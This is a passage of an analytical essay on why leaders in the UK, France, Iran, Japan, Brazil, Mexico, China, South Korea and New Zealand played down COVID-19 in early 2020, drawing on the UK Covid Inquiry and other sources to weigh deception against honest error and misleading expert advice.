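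On 18 February, the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that handles emergencies, told COBR that officials still had to draw up a clear plan of activity. Hancock has acknowledged that by then there was no rulebook, only a 2011 strategy for pandemic flu. He also testified that Public Health England, which ran the testing system, told him that day that it could not keep the system going beyond the first few hundred cases. Johnson said nobody told him either of these things.

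On 24 February, just after Italy had sealed off 11 towns, Shafi emailed Vallance and others that he wanted to start "exposing" the prime minister to the decisions he might soon have to make. So far, he wrote, "it's been fairly abstract with him I think". Two days later Hancock told COBR that the reasonable worst-case scenario was close to becoming what the government should expect, but Johnson did not remember hearing about that either.

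If infections grew as fast in late February as Arnold's team found they did in March, they rose about eightfold in the 11 days between the two Cabinet meetings. The number of infections was still small, and nobody was proposing a lockdown in mid-February. But the government lost time it could have used to expand testing, buy protective equipment and decide what it would do when containment failed.

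### The paper of 28 February

On 28 February Johnson received a paper from Katharine Hammond, the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, on the possible scale of the epidemic in Britain. She wrote that in a reasonable worst-case scenario about half the population would fall ill and up to 520,000 people could die, and that these numbers were for planning and "not a prediction".

The worst case of 520,000 deaths was less extreme than it sounds. The planners assumed that 80% of people, about 54 million, would catch the virus, which implies that about 1% of those infected would die. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* later estimated that the virus killed 1.0% of the people it infected in England at the start of the first wave, so the planners had the death rate about right. Their figure was a fair guess at what would happen if nobody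 tried to stop the virus, and it was a worst case only because people were bound to do something.

Johnson told the inquiry that he found the number horrifying and "couldn't believe it". He was also confused, with some reason. Hammond had written that the epidemic might resemble a bad flu pandemic or be milder, and Johnson could not see how the same paper could allow for half a million deaths. "Which is it?" he remembered asking his officials. A probability for each outcome would have helped, because without one a reader could believe in the mild version if they wanted to.

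According to Shafi's handwritten notes of that day's meeting, Johnson asked what the strategy was and when he would have to take big decisions. The notes also contain the line "biggest damage done by overreaction". Johnson said he was leaving both possibilities open, and the official record of the meeting partly supports him, because it shows that he called for a "major ramp-up" of preparations across government and agreed to early emergency legislation. Hammond, too, had written that the government must balance precaution against overreaction, but she added that the risk of overreacting was falling as cases spread, a qualification Johnson's remark left out.

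### The first days of March

Johnson chaired COBR for the first time on 2 March. He heard that officials had failed to find the source of the last two British infections, and that the virus was spreading freely in France and Germany. Whitty advised him not to bring in restrictions too early, which partly explains why the government did so little in the next ten days.

At a press conference the following day, Johnson said that Britain was extremely well prepared. Officials had told him so, and the government's draft action plan contained nearly the same words. But on or about 1 March he had visited a Public Health England laboratory in north London, and he told the inquiry that he came away feeling that its staff "weren't really as across the situation" as he had believed. By then he had also read Hammond's paper. This was downplaying, because by his own account he had begun to doubt the assurances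 he was repeating.

At the same press conference, Johnson told reporters that he had recently shaken hands with everybody at a hospital and was still shaking hands. He had shaken hands with patients at a London hospital on 1 March. Johnson, who later spent three nights in intensive care with COVID-19, told the inquiry that he had wanted to be encouraging and should have been more careful. By Przeworski's test, a leader who keeps shaking hands probably believes his own reassurance.

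That afternoon's reassurance was unusual for Johnson, who said very little about the virus in public during February, whereas Trump talked about it constantly. The British government failed more by staying silent than by making optimistic speeches.

The most direct evidence of Johnson's motives is a private message that Cummings sent on 3 March to Lee Cain, Johnson's communications director. Cummings wrote that Johnson "doesn't think it's a big deal", expected something like swine flu, and "thinks his main danger is talking economy into a slump". Cummings later became one of Johnson's fiercest critics, but at the time he was still Johnson's closest adviser and had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague. Johnson warned the inquiry against relying on Cummings's account of his words, but then conceded that, if asked on 3 March what would do lasting damage, he would probably have said "what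 we do to fight it". On 5 March, Hancock was discussing with Johnson's aides how to make Johnson stop saying "business as usual".

Fear for the economy is therefore the best documented of Johnson's possible incentives. It appears in the Greenwich speech, the Cabinet minutes of 14 February, Shafi's notes and Cummings's message, and Johnson admitted to a version of it. Share prices and elections hardly feature in the British evidence from these weeks. But Johnson's fear for the economy made sense only because he doubted the forecasts. Someone who expected 520,000 deaths would not have thought talking about them was the main threat to the economy.

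### The inquiry's findings

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on 20 November 2025 and summed up the response of all four UK governments, in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, as "too little, too late". Its chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month" in which the response should have sped up but did not, and said the crisis had needed "leadership from the very top".

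Hallett attributed the delay mainly to poor information and a lack of urgency, made worse by "misleading assurances" from the health department and a general belief that Britain was well prepared. She did not attribute it to fear for the economy or for votes. She also held Johnson's temperament partly responsible. According to BBC News, she found that he had been too optimistic and had concentrated on other priorities. Hancock had tried harder than any other minister to alarm Johnson, yet the misleading assurances came from his department. A prime minister who is told that a danger is serious, but that the department in charge is ready for it, has some excuse for leaving it to that department.

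Some Conservatives rejected the verdict. Uddin's *Covid inquiry latest* reported that Michael Gove, a senior minister in 2020, warned against "oversimplifying", and that Nadine Dorries, a junior health minister at the time, called the report "sensationalist". But Hallett's criticism of the government's response in February does not depend much on hindsight, because she based it on things that ministers or officials knew at the time, such as the 80% planning figure and the limits of the testing system.

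The present Labour government replied to the inquiry on 25 March 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), ministers accepted that there had been "a failure to respond quickly enough" and broadly agreed with the inquiry's 19 recommendations. Admitting the failure was politically easy for them because their opponents had been in power at the time.

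Ministers were more guarded about Hallett's recommendation that governments publish expert advice as early as possible in an emergency, which would limit their own freedom. In 2020 the public could not read the advice of SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, until 29 May. Ministers promised to publish more, but said that full disclosure might sometimes have "unintended or harmful outcomes" and that the government of the day should decide. A future prime minister could therefore still describe a threat as smaller than the advisers believe, without the public being able to check.

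### How far to trust the 23,000 figure

News coverage of the report focused on the estimate that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. The modellers also moved the voluntary measures a week earlier, so the estimate is for a scenario in which the government asked people to avoid contact on 9 March and locked down on 16 March.

Knock's team estimated that an earlier lockdown would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives, a wide range. They counted only deaths up to 1 July, and warned that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also introduced its autumn measures earlier.

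Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The inquiry has since admitted that its wording was too strong. The criticism has less force against the estimate itself, because other models also put the figure in the tens of thousands. Arnold and colleagues estimate 34,000 and cite two other estimates, of 28,000 and 30,000.

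These models may overstate the benefit of acting earlier. Arnold's team assumed that each set of measures would have slowed the virus just as much if introduced seven days sooner. But by 23 March people had watched Italy's hospitals fill up and had begun to hear of deaths in their own towns. A week earlier, they might have been less willing to comply. The benefit would then have been smaller, but still large, because the epidemic was doubling every three or four days.

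The figure measures the harm from one week's delay in March, not from the time lost in February. The inquiry also thought that if restrictions had begun when there were fewer cases, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary, but it did not quantify this.

### Did past false alarms mislead all of Whitehall?

Johnson's main defence was that nobody around him had seen the danger clearly. Ministers and officials remembered that the SARS, MERS and swine flu outbreaks had done little harm in Britain, and they assumed the new virus would be similar. He called this "fallacious inductive logic" and said that he had made the mistake along with the whole of Whitehall (the ministries and the civil service).

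Johnson could fairly say that the false alarm over swine flu had misled officials before it misled him. In July 2009 British planners used a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but fewer than 500 people died. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports Hallett's finding that the mild outbreak "lulled" the country into a false sense of security. The 2011 pandemic plan, which officials were still using in February 2020, assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did and that its effects would be mild.

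But his reasoning was as bad as he admitted. Planners choose a worst case that probably won't happen. If such scenarios come true one time in ten, the chance that none of four would come true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Johnson had seen BSE, SARS, swine flu and MERS all turn out better than feared in Britain, but he should have expected that even if the planners had judged every risk correctly.

The earlier threats had also faded for reasons specific to them. Britain escaped SARS because other countries contained it, but by 6 February Johnson's advisers were telling him that China had probably lost control of the new virus. Swine flu was mild, whereas COVID-19 was killing about 2% of known patients. When Keith put this last difference to Johnson, he replied that it was "entirely correct".

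BSE was an especially strange precedent for staying calm. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to show that British beef was safe. Six years later the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of it, far below the worst projections, so Johnson was right that the forecasts had been too high. But he seems to have remembered only the cost of the response, even though BSE is Britain's best-known example of ministers reassuring the public about a danger that turned out to be real.

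Doubting a forecast also does not justify doing nothing about it. A prime minister who thought there was only a 5% chance of 520,000 deaths should still have acted as though 26,000 lives were at stake. Johnson said that if he had understood the danger, he would have put "huge quantities of time and effort and money" into testing and protective equipment. Those were sensible purchases for someone who was unsure, because they cost far less than a lockdown and would have been useful against many other diseases.

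Not everyone was misled. By 6 February, Vallance expected the virus to sweep the world, and Hancock had been telephoning about it since early January. The more complacent people had mostly seen less of the evidence, and Johnson saw less of it than he could have. If he had chaired COBR on 29 January, he would have heard Whitty explain that there would be a pandemic if China failed to contain the virus. He could also have asked for SAGE's minutes, which ran to eight or nine pages, but he told the inquiry that he looked at them only occasionally and relied on summaries from Whitty and Vallance.

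False alarms could have made Johnson doubt the forecast or fear being blamed for an expensive mistake. Nearly all the British evidence is of doubt. When he brought up BSE, he talked about how wrong the numbers had been and how much the response had cost the country. Nothing he or his aides wrote in the messages shown at the hearing suggests that he feared ending up like Bachelot-Narquin, the French minister whose critics never forgave her for buying too many vaccines.

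### Four governments under different parties

Johnson's character and interests cannot be the whole explanation, because the other governments in the United Kingdom were slow as well. The Scottish National Party ran Scotland, Labour ran Wales, and a coalition led by the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin ran Northern Ireland. Health is devolved, so each had its own health minister and chief medical officer. Hallett found that all four governments, including the British government, had seriously failed to appreciate the danger.

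The comparison is particularly hard to reconcile with electoral explanations. Scotland and Wales were due to vote in May 2021, three years before Johnson had to face a general election. If a distant election makes leaders bolder, he should have acted before Nicola Sturgeon in Scotland and Mark Drakeford in Wales, but he didn't. If a close election makes leaders more careful to protect the public, Sturgeon and Drakeford should have acted before him, but they didn't either.

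The fact that all four governments were slow is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because they did not decide independently. The inquiry found that the other three relied too much on the government in London to lead. They depended on the same scientific committee and flu plan, and they could not borrow enough to pay millions of people to stay at home. If the London government's complacency spread to them, Johnson's own motives could have delayed all four.

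But the devolved governments caused some of the delay themselves. Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that David Crossman, the chief scientist for health in the Scottish government, had no role in the response until March 2020. She blamed Scotland's chief medical officer for failing to involve him. Sturgeon and Drakeford also didn't need London's money to speak more frankly than Johnson. Either could have told voters in February that up to 80% of them might catch the virus, a figure that Hallett says all four governments knew.

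## How did leaders in other countries behave under other pressures?

Comparing Britain's four governments reveals little about their leaders' motives because the governments were so closely tied. Governments elsewhere decided more independently and faced more varied pressures.

| Place | Next vote, as of early 2020 | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| France | Municipal, 15 March 2020 | Fear of seeming to manipulate the vote |
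| Iran | Parliamentary, 21 February 2020 | Trade with China |
| Japan | General, by October 2021 | Olympic Games due on 24 July 2020 |
| Brazil | Presidential, October 2022 | Jobs |
| Mexico | President could not stand again | Jobs |
| Milan | Mayoral, 2021 | Trade and tourism |
| Wuhan | None | Superiors in the province and in Beijing |
| South Korea | Parliamentary, 15 April 2020 | Trade with China |
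| New Zealand | General, 19 September 2020 | Tourism |

### France kept its vote on schedule

President Emmanuel Macron's young party badly needed to elect mayors and councillors in March. Although Macron was not on the ballot, Brookings' *France at war against the coronavirus* (2020) describes the vote as a possible referendum on him.

Macron's health minister, the doctor Agnès Buzyn, was alert to the virus early. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), the report of a Senate inquiry, found that she told Macron and the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, about it on 11 January. On 24 January she said publicly that the virus was unlikely to reach France, and the first three French cases were found the same day. Her statement was a mistake rather than downplaying, because French modellers and WHO's decisions supported it.

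Buzyn's later conduct is harder to defend. She says she warned Philippe on 30 January that the elections could probably not go ahead. On 15 February she resigned to run for mayor of Paris, because the party's candidate had withdrawn and she did not want to leave the party in difficulty. The day after the vote, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's summary of an interview, she said she had left the ministry in tears, knowing that a "tsunami" was coming, and that every campaign meeting had frightened her. She may be claiming foresight after the fact, as people who missed a disaster often do, but Le Quotidien du Médecin also carried a news agency report that she had asked Macron, in vain, to postpone the first round. If she is telling the truth, she campaigned for a month while privately expecting a catastrophe, partly out of party loyalty.

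The rest of the government sent mixed messages. On 4 March its spokeswoman said France was "not in an epidemic stage" and pointed out that flu affects millions of French people every year, as Przeworski recounts. The next day Macron said that an epidemic was "inevitable" (Medical Xpress' *Macron warns over virus epidemic as death toll rises* (2020)). On 6 March he went to the theatre to encourage people to keep going out, according to a New York Times article discussed in *France president also underestimated the virus*. Macron probably wasn't trying to conceal the danger, since he called an epidemic inevitable ten days before a vote.

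On 12 March, President Macron's new scientific council told him that hundreds of thousands could die if nobody stopped the virus. That evening, in the Élysée's *Allocution du Président de la République sur le coronavirus* (2020), he called the epidemic France's gravest health crisis in a century and announced that schools would close but the municipal elections would go ahead.

The government's scientific advisers had not asked it to cancel the vote, so it did not overrule them by going ahead. In its opinion of 14 March, the Conseil scientifique COVID-19 (2020) recalled finding no scientific argument that cancelling the first round would slow the epidemic, as long as polling stations kept voters apart. It thought voting was no riskier than shopping for food. According to a news report archived by CIMPLE (2020), Buzyn's successor, Olivier Véran, had made the same comparison on 10 March while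 urging people to vote. The council also wanted restaurants, cinemas and most shops to close without delay, and Philippe announced the closures that evening, hours before the polls opened. The government therefore announced some unpopular measures before the vote, although Macron did not announce the full lockdown until the day after it.

The election also gave Macron reasons both to postpone the vote and to go ahead with it. When rumours of a postponement spread on 12 March, Christian Jacob, the leader of the main conservative party, called the idea a "coup d'état" to spare Macron's party a "debacle". The party did do badly. A president who cared only about winning town halls might have been glad to postpone, but his opponents would have accused him of cheating. The scientists warned Véran that the government's measures had to look free of political calculation. If the election distorted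 Macron's decisions, it was probably because he feared being accused of cheating.

The best evidence that French ministers misled the public is about masks. Deroche and her colleagues found that the state's stock of masks had shrunk from nearly 2 billion in 2009 to about 100 million in 2019, and that the government knowingly hid the shortage during the crisis. Opposition parties controlled the Senate, but witnesses at its hearings conceded that officials had often exaggerated the number of masks. Ministers would have wanted to hide such an embarrassing failure even without an election. A criminal investigation of Philippe, Buzyn and Véran for failing to fight a disaster ended in 2025 without a trial (Euronews, 2025).

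### Iran put off restrictions until after the election

Iran's rulers were in little danger of losing the parliamentary election of 21 February, because an official watchdog had disqualified thousands of candidates. But they needed a high turnout, and a frank warning about an epidemic would have kept people at home. The armed forces had shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January, killing all 176 people on board, and according to PBS the government "desperately wanted" voters to turn out and restore its legitimacy.

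Iranian officials denied on 5 and 13 February that anyone in the country had the virus. On 19 February they announced the first two cases, both patients who had died in Qom, so the virus had probably been spreading for weeks.

The same day, General Gholamreza Jalali, the civil defence head who had made the 13 February denial, sent guidelines to the interior minister and the armed forces. Alavi (2020) published them in *Document Proves the Iranian Government Ignored Warnings about Coronavirus* on IranWire, a news site run by Iranian exiles. One provision called for tighter control of public gatherings "(after the elections)". The guidelines tie a delay to a vote more plainly than any document from Washington, London or Paris, but the delay was only two or three days, and they do not show when officials first knew of the outbreak.

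President Hassan Rouhani said that the government learned of the virus on 19 February and told people at once, when it could have waited two more days for the vote (Al Arabiya's *Iran covered up coronavirus to boost election turnout* (2020)). This is a reasonable point, although the government may no longer have been able to keep the outbreak secret. A doctor whose brother died in Qom on 16 February had asked for a coronavirus test the next day, and he later reported the outbreak.

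The evidence of a longer cover-up comes mostly from anonymous officials. They told Reuters, in an investigation carried by Majalla as *Elections, Ties with China Shaped Iran's Coronavirus Response*, that doctors had warned the health ministry by mid-January and that "the ministry silenced everyone". One senior official said the authorities had kept quiet to avoid unsettling the public before the vote and to protect trade and diplomatic ties with China. He also said they knew of domestic cases in early January, which is doubtful because nobody in Iran could have tested for the virus until China published its genetic sequence on 10 January. Before then, doctors could have known only that an unusual pneumonia was spreading. A deputy health minister, Reza Malekzadeh, said the ministry had mistaken the early deaths for influenza, but admitted "some delay" in telling the public.

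Iran's leaders kept reassuring the public after the election on 21 February, which suggests that the election was not their only motive. Turnout was 42%, the lowest since the 1979 revolution (Ynet News' *Iran announces low poll turnout, blames coronavirus "propaganda"*). Two days after the vote, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, accused foreign media of using the virus to discourage voters. On 24 February another deputy health minister, Iraj Harirchi, repeatedly mopped his brow while denying a cover-up, and he tested positive the next day (The Iran Primer). On 3 March Khamenei wore protective gloves to give a speech in which he said the problem would not last long (Al-Monitor (2020)). Turnout was no longer at stake by then, but his government was still weak and had an important trading partner to consider.

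### Japan and the Olympics

Shinzo Abe, the Japanese prime minister, did not need to hold a general election for more than a year, but Tokyo was due to host the Olympics. On 14 March he told reporters that Japan would overcome the virus and hold the Games as planned. Ten days later he and the International Olympic Committee postponed them. Tokyo's governor, Yuriko Koike, did not begin to warn of a possible lockdown until 23 March. Opponents accused the authorities of testing few people to keep the case count low for the sake of the Games.

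The timing fits that accusation, but little else supports it. Health officials had another reason to ration tests: even mild cases had to be hospitalised at the time, so wide testing could have filled the beds. Abe also asked every school in the country to close on 27 February, two weeks before Macron announced the same in France. Closing schools was unlikely to persuade athletes and tourists that Japan was safe. Hope for the Games probably did influence what Abe said about July, but it did not stop him from taking a drastic, visible measure in February.

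### Brazil, Mexico and Milan tried to keep people at work

President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil said openly that he was worried about jobs. His first statements, translated in *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021), were conventional. On 6 March he told Brazilians to follow the experts' advice. On 12 March he said his supporters should rethink the rallies against Congress and the Supreme Court that they had planned for the 15th. He then joined one of the rallies and bumped fists with the crowd, although many people who had just travelled with him to the United States had caught the virus and he was waiting for a test result.

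On 24 March, in a broadcast that every television and radio station had to carry, Bolsonaro accused the media of spreading hysteria and urged state and local authorities to reopen shops and schools. He said that if he caught the virus, his athletic past meant he would have at most "a little cold". This was downplaying, since his own health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, was saying the opposite and defending the restrictions. Bolsonaro fired Mandetta in April.

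Bolsonaro's concern for jobs may well have been sincere. On 31 March, in a milder speech, he asked what would become of street vendors and day labourers, who could not earn anything at home. But that concern does not explain the rally, which was a show of support for him against Congress and the court. He probably also wanted to avoid blame. State governors had ordered most of the closures, and on 8 April he said that such measures were the "sole responsibility" of governors and mayors and that nobody had consulted his government. He could therefore side with people who had lost their jobs and leave governors and mayors to answer for the restrictions.

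His words also encouraged people to go out and shop, as a leader worried about shops would want. Ajzenman and colleagues used location data from 60 million phones to compare places that had voted for him with places that had not. After the rally and the broadcast, the share of people staying near home fell by about two percentage points in the places that had voted for him, relative to the others, and people there spent more in person. Recorded infections also rose there about six days later.

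Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president, was a leftist who had little in common politically with Bolsonaro. The constitution limited him to one term, but his party faced congressional elections in 2021. The Tony Blair Institute's *Pandemic Populism* (2020) quotes him as saying in March that the pandemic "won't do anything to us". He kept meeting large crowds and encouraging people to shop, and in a video on 22 March he said families who could afford to eat out should keep doing so because it helped the economy. More than half of Mexico's workers had informal jobs, so a lockdown without generous support would have hurt them quickly.

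It is less clear that López Obrador was ignoring his advisers. Hugo López-Gatell, the epidemiologist in charge of Mexico's response, defended López Obrador's contact with crowds by saying that the president's force was moral, not a force of contagion. López-Gatell may have been telling the president what he wanted to hear, but López Obrador was at least not contradicting his adviser.

Milan's mayor, Giuseppe Sala, shared a video on 27 February with the slogan "Milan doesn't stop", made for a group of local restaurants. Four days earlier, the government had sealed off towns less than an hour's drive away. Rival party leaders agreed with Sala. Matteo Salvini, of the far-right League, called for Italy to reopen, and Nicola Zingaretti, of the centre-left Democrats, came to Milan for an aperitif to encourage people to go out. Zingaretti announced on 7 March that he had the virus. The next day,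 the government restricted movement throughout Lombardy, Milan's region.

Sala later said that he had perhaps been wrong and that nobody had yet understood how virulent the virus was. "Nobody" is too strong, given what was happening in the sealed towns, but Zingaretti's trip suggests that at least one of these politicians believed the reassurance. The economic motive is clearer here than in most capitals, because the slogan was about keeping the city open for business.

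### Wuhan's officials had no voters

On 31 December and again on 11 January, Wuhan's health commission said it had found no obvious signs of transmission between people. On 15 January it admitted that transmission was possible but called the risk of sustained spread low. Meanwhile, the police had reprimanded doctors for sharing warnings online. Przeworski thinks the city's authorities were clearly trying to hide the outbreak from the central leadership, but he leaves open how dangerous they thought it was.

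Local officials in Wuhan had an incentive to hide bad news from their superiors, because higher officials decide whether a Chinese mayor is promoted. The official count stayed at 41 cases from 11 to 16 January, when Hubei province's political leaders were holding their annual meetings. The mayor, Zhou Xianwang, suggested another reason when he said on state television on 27 January that a local government could release such information only with authorisation from above. Either the rule or fear of his superiors would have kept him quiet, so we can't tell from his silence alone which mattered more.

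It also suited the central government to have local officials take the blame. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The central government did not warn the public until 20 January. For at least those six days, national leaders knew more than they said, without pressure from an election or an opposition party.

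### Some leaders acted early with an election ahead

South Korea was due to elect its parliament on 15 April, but its government still tested widely, traced contacts and published detailed information about where infected people had been. President Moon Jae-in's approval had risen by late March, according to Eurasia Group's *Will coronavirus doom incumbents' reelection prospects?* (2020). South Korea's example suggests that an approaching election does not reliably make governments hide epidemics.

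But South Korea was also unusually well prepared. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, had infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the government had angered the public by refusing to name the affected hospitals. Parliament then changed the law so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency. In 2020 officials therefore had the tests, and they had seen secrecy damage a government. The election may even have encouraged them to act, because voters remembered MERS. An upcoming election could therefore make a South Korean president more open about an outbreak, even though it could lead an Iranian president to stay silent.

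Moon was optimistic too. On 13 February he told the heads of the country's largest companies that the outbreak would end soon. Five days later officials found the first case in a huge outbreak at a church in Daegu. His remark would be as notorious as Trump's if South Korea had then failed to contain the virus.

Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, faced a general election in September, and tourism was the country's largest export industry. She still closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March and announced a national lockdown on 23 March. Johnson announced Britain's lockdown on the same day, but by then Britain had recorded more than 300 deaths from the virus, while New Zealand had 102 known cases and no deaths. Ardern acted weeks earlier than Johnson relative to the size of each country's epidemic.

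Distance gave her much of that advantage. New Zealand is a remote group of islands, the virus arrived late, and she had seen what happened in Italy. She could also hope to eliminate the virus, which made a strict lockdown easier to justify to voters than one that would only slow the spread. But having few cases does not guarantee early action, and she still chose to accept a severe economic loss six months before an election.

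Poland's government closed schools, bars and restaurants in mid-March, when the country had only about 100 cases and President Andrzej Duda, the ruling party's ally, was due to face voters on 10 May. But for weeks it insisted on holding the election, which it expected Duda to win, on time and by post. It gave up a few days before the planned date.

None of these governments could be sure how voters would react. Eurasia Group cites older research in which leaders' approval rose by 16% in wars and fell by 17% after currency devaluations. Whether a leader had reason to announce strict measures or avoid them depended on whether they expected voters to see the virus as a war or a recession.

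### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The Tony Blair Institute found that 12 of the 17 leaders it classed as populists, politicians who claim to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite, took the virus seriously. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, for example, locked down before anyone in his country had died. Someone who looked only at Trump, Bolsonaro and López Obrador would conclude that populists play down epidemics, and choosing cases this selectively could support almost any theory.

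Even a complete list depends on how downplaying is defined. The institute judged leaders mainly by their policies, so it counted Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, as serious while noting that he had tried to play the virus down at the end of February. The definition used here concerns public statements, so he might belong with the leaders who downplayed the virus. Ajzenman's team reduced a similar problem by measuring how much of the front pages of four leading newspapers covered Bolsonaro's opposition to social distancing and using the two dates that stood out, which is safer than picking the speeches that sound worst in hindsight.

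Hindsight also affects which leaders become famous for downplaying the virus. Journalists and inquiries have searched hardest for misleading statements in countries where many people died. If a president said the same things in a country where few people died, probably nobody has gone through his private messages and he has kept his reputation.

A single good case can still refute a sweeping claim. Wuhan shows that officials can conceal an epidemic even without elections, and South Korea shows that a government can respond vigorously just before one. But these cases are too few to show how much an approaching election usually matters. Suppose only four things affected a government's response: whether an election was near, whether the country remembered SARS or MERS, whether it could test widely, and whether it could easily close its borders. Even if each had only two values, there would be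 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but the table above has only nine places. Separating the effect of elections from the other factors would take data on many more governments, and a measure of their response that wasn't chosen to produce a particular answer.

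## Were leaders hiding the danger or failing to believe in it?

Przeworski thinks most leaders who downplayed the virus were under an illusion rather than manipulating the public. His evidence is that they exposed themselves to infection. Wuhan held a People's Congress of more than 500 people on 11 January, and Xi Jinping was still travelling without a mask a week later. Macron visited an old people's home, and Trump received Bolsonaro at his Florida club and kept shaking hands after Americans had begun to die.

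These examples prove less than they seem to, because someone can expect a catastrophe next month and still be fairly safe today. If 25,000 people in France had the virus in early March, about one person in 2,700 was infected. A president who met 100 people at the theatre would have had about a 4% chance of meeting anyone infected. Leaders may also shake hands to keep the public calm, since refusing could cause alarm.

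Censorship, which Przeworski treats as a sign of manipulation, is ambiguous too. He lists Algeria, Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela among the countries that made it a crime to publicise information about the virus, but a government might also punish people for spreading warnings it sincerely thinks are false.

Other evidence separates the explanations better.

| Evidence | Deception | Honest error | Belief shaped by interest |
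|---|---|---|---|
| Private remarks | More worried than public ones | As calm as public ones | As calm as public ones |
| Quiet preparations | Extensive | Few | Few |
| Change of message | When the public can see the danger | Soon after advisers change their minds | When reassurance stops being useful |
| Proof demanded | No clear pattern | The same for good and bad news | More for bad news |

Trump's private conversations with Woodward suggest that he deceived the public, while the messages and notes about Johnson show that Johnson was as calm in private as in public.

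Neither Johnson nor Trump prepared like someone who expected the worst, though Britain's health department did. In his *Second Witness Statement* (2023) to the Covid inquiry, Hancock says that from about 20 January Whitty put the chance of a pandemic at 50/50. Hancock and his top civil servant then put the whole department to work on the virus, and on 28 January they set a goal of having a vaccine within a year. Johnson did nothing comparable until March, and Trump's budget office was cutting Azar's funding request.

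Trump also took longer than Johnson to follow his advisers. His task force concluded on 21 February that the country would soon need social distancing, but he did not ask Americans to avoid gatherings until 16 March. He would probably have changed course sooner if he had been honestly mistaken. Johnson changed course within days of his scientists, which fits an honest mistake well. But by then the crisis in Italy was on television, so a leader who had been lying would have had to change course at about the same time.

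### How expert advice misled ministers

Honest error is most plausible in Britain, where ministers could point to bad advice on almost every important question. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), on the country's preparedness, found that Britain was widely believed, at home and abroad, to be among the best-prepared countries in the world, but its only pandemic strategy was the 2011 flu plan. Hallett also criticised "groupthink" among advisers and found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion.

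A flu plan was a poor guide to a coronavirus. According to BBC News, the planners could accept that flu would spread because they hoped to have a vaccine quickly and to use antiviral drugs in the meantime. In early 2020 doctors had neither for COVID-19. Britain also had little in place to stop an epidemic. Duncan Selbie, the head of Public Health England, told the inquiry that he had never planned or pushed for mass testing. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore had made such plans after SARS and MERS.

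Scientists also advised against some precautions. Hancock says that he quarantined people returning from Wuhan in February against scientific advice. WHO had advised against travel restrictions, so a leader could have kept the borders open because of that advice rather than to protect airlines or trade deals. As late as 2 April, WHO said there was no documented case of transmission by someone without symptoms. Hancock says his greatest regret is not pushing harder on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus.

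The most damaging error was misjudging how much time was left. Patrick Vallance later told a parliamentary committee that the advice changed in mid-March, when modellers saw that the epidemic was doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. If hospitals will be full after six more doublings, they fill in 36 days when each doubling takes six days, but in 18 when it takes three. If new measures take two weeks to reduce admissions, the faster rate leaves the government four days to decide.

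Hancock says the realisation that Britain was only about two weeks behind Italy came between 10 and 14 March. Hallett found that government scientists had at first advised waiting until the epidemic was nearer its peak, partly to build up immunity in the population, according to a BBC story quoted in Briefly's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. She also found that Whitty "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment", according to BBC News, although containment had failed by 12 March.

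Bad advice can therefore explain much of the delay in imposing restrictions, but not why ministers sounded calmer than their advisers. If Hancock is right about the 50/50 estimate, ministers who said in late January that the risk was low and the country was well prepared had important information that the public lacked.

Ministers also did not have to accept the advice. Hancock overruled the scientists on the Wuhan quarantine, and other governments had reached different conclusions from the same facts. In a later post for the Behavioural Insights Team, which the British government set up to apply behavioural science to policy, a witness who had advised the government on behaviour wrote that the alternative was known at the time and "looked like South Korea". The witness added that Germany immediately recruited 20,000 extra contact tracers while British officials were talking about stopping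 contact tracing.

### Did scientists say the public would tire of restrictions?

On 9 March, the day Italy extended its restrictions to the whole country, Whitty told reporters that "if we go too early, people will understandably get fatigued". Vallance made a similar argument three days later. Johnson told the inquiry that both men had repeatedly warned him about "behavioural fatigue", and Hancock attributes the idea to SPI-B, the group of behavioural scientists that advised SAGE.

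Members of SPI-B deny responsibility for the idea of behavioural fatigue. In *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020), the psychologist Nigel Harvey tried to trace its source and found no one willing to accept responsibility. The Behavioural Insights Team also denied responsibility, although an interview with its head, David Halpern, had strongly implied that he was the source. One official told a journalist that the main advocate was Whitty, who had seen patients stop taking their medicine. Hallett cites the episode as an example of fragmented advice for which nobody was accountable.

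The behavioural scientists' account is self-serving, since the idea turned out badly, but the research they cite supports it. In its post, the Behavioural Insights Team cites an early review by James Rubin and colleagues, which found that people usually complied with quarantine. It also cites records from American cities in 1918 and 1919, where compliance began to weaken only in later lockdowns. The team says it told the government that most people would comply and keep complying.

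Harvey, who had signed an open letter with 680 other behavioural scientists asking the government for its evidence, found very little. In 13 surveys during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, people in Hong Kong gradually stopped keeping their distance. But they had also become less worried about the virus, so they may have seen less reason to bother. By contrast, in a study of 333 Canadian nurses who had been in quarantine during SARS, those who had spent longest in quarantine avoided the most contact a year later.

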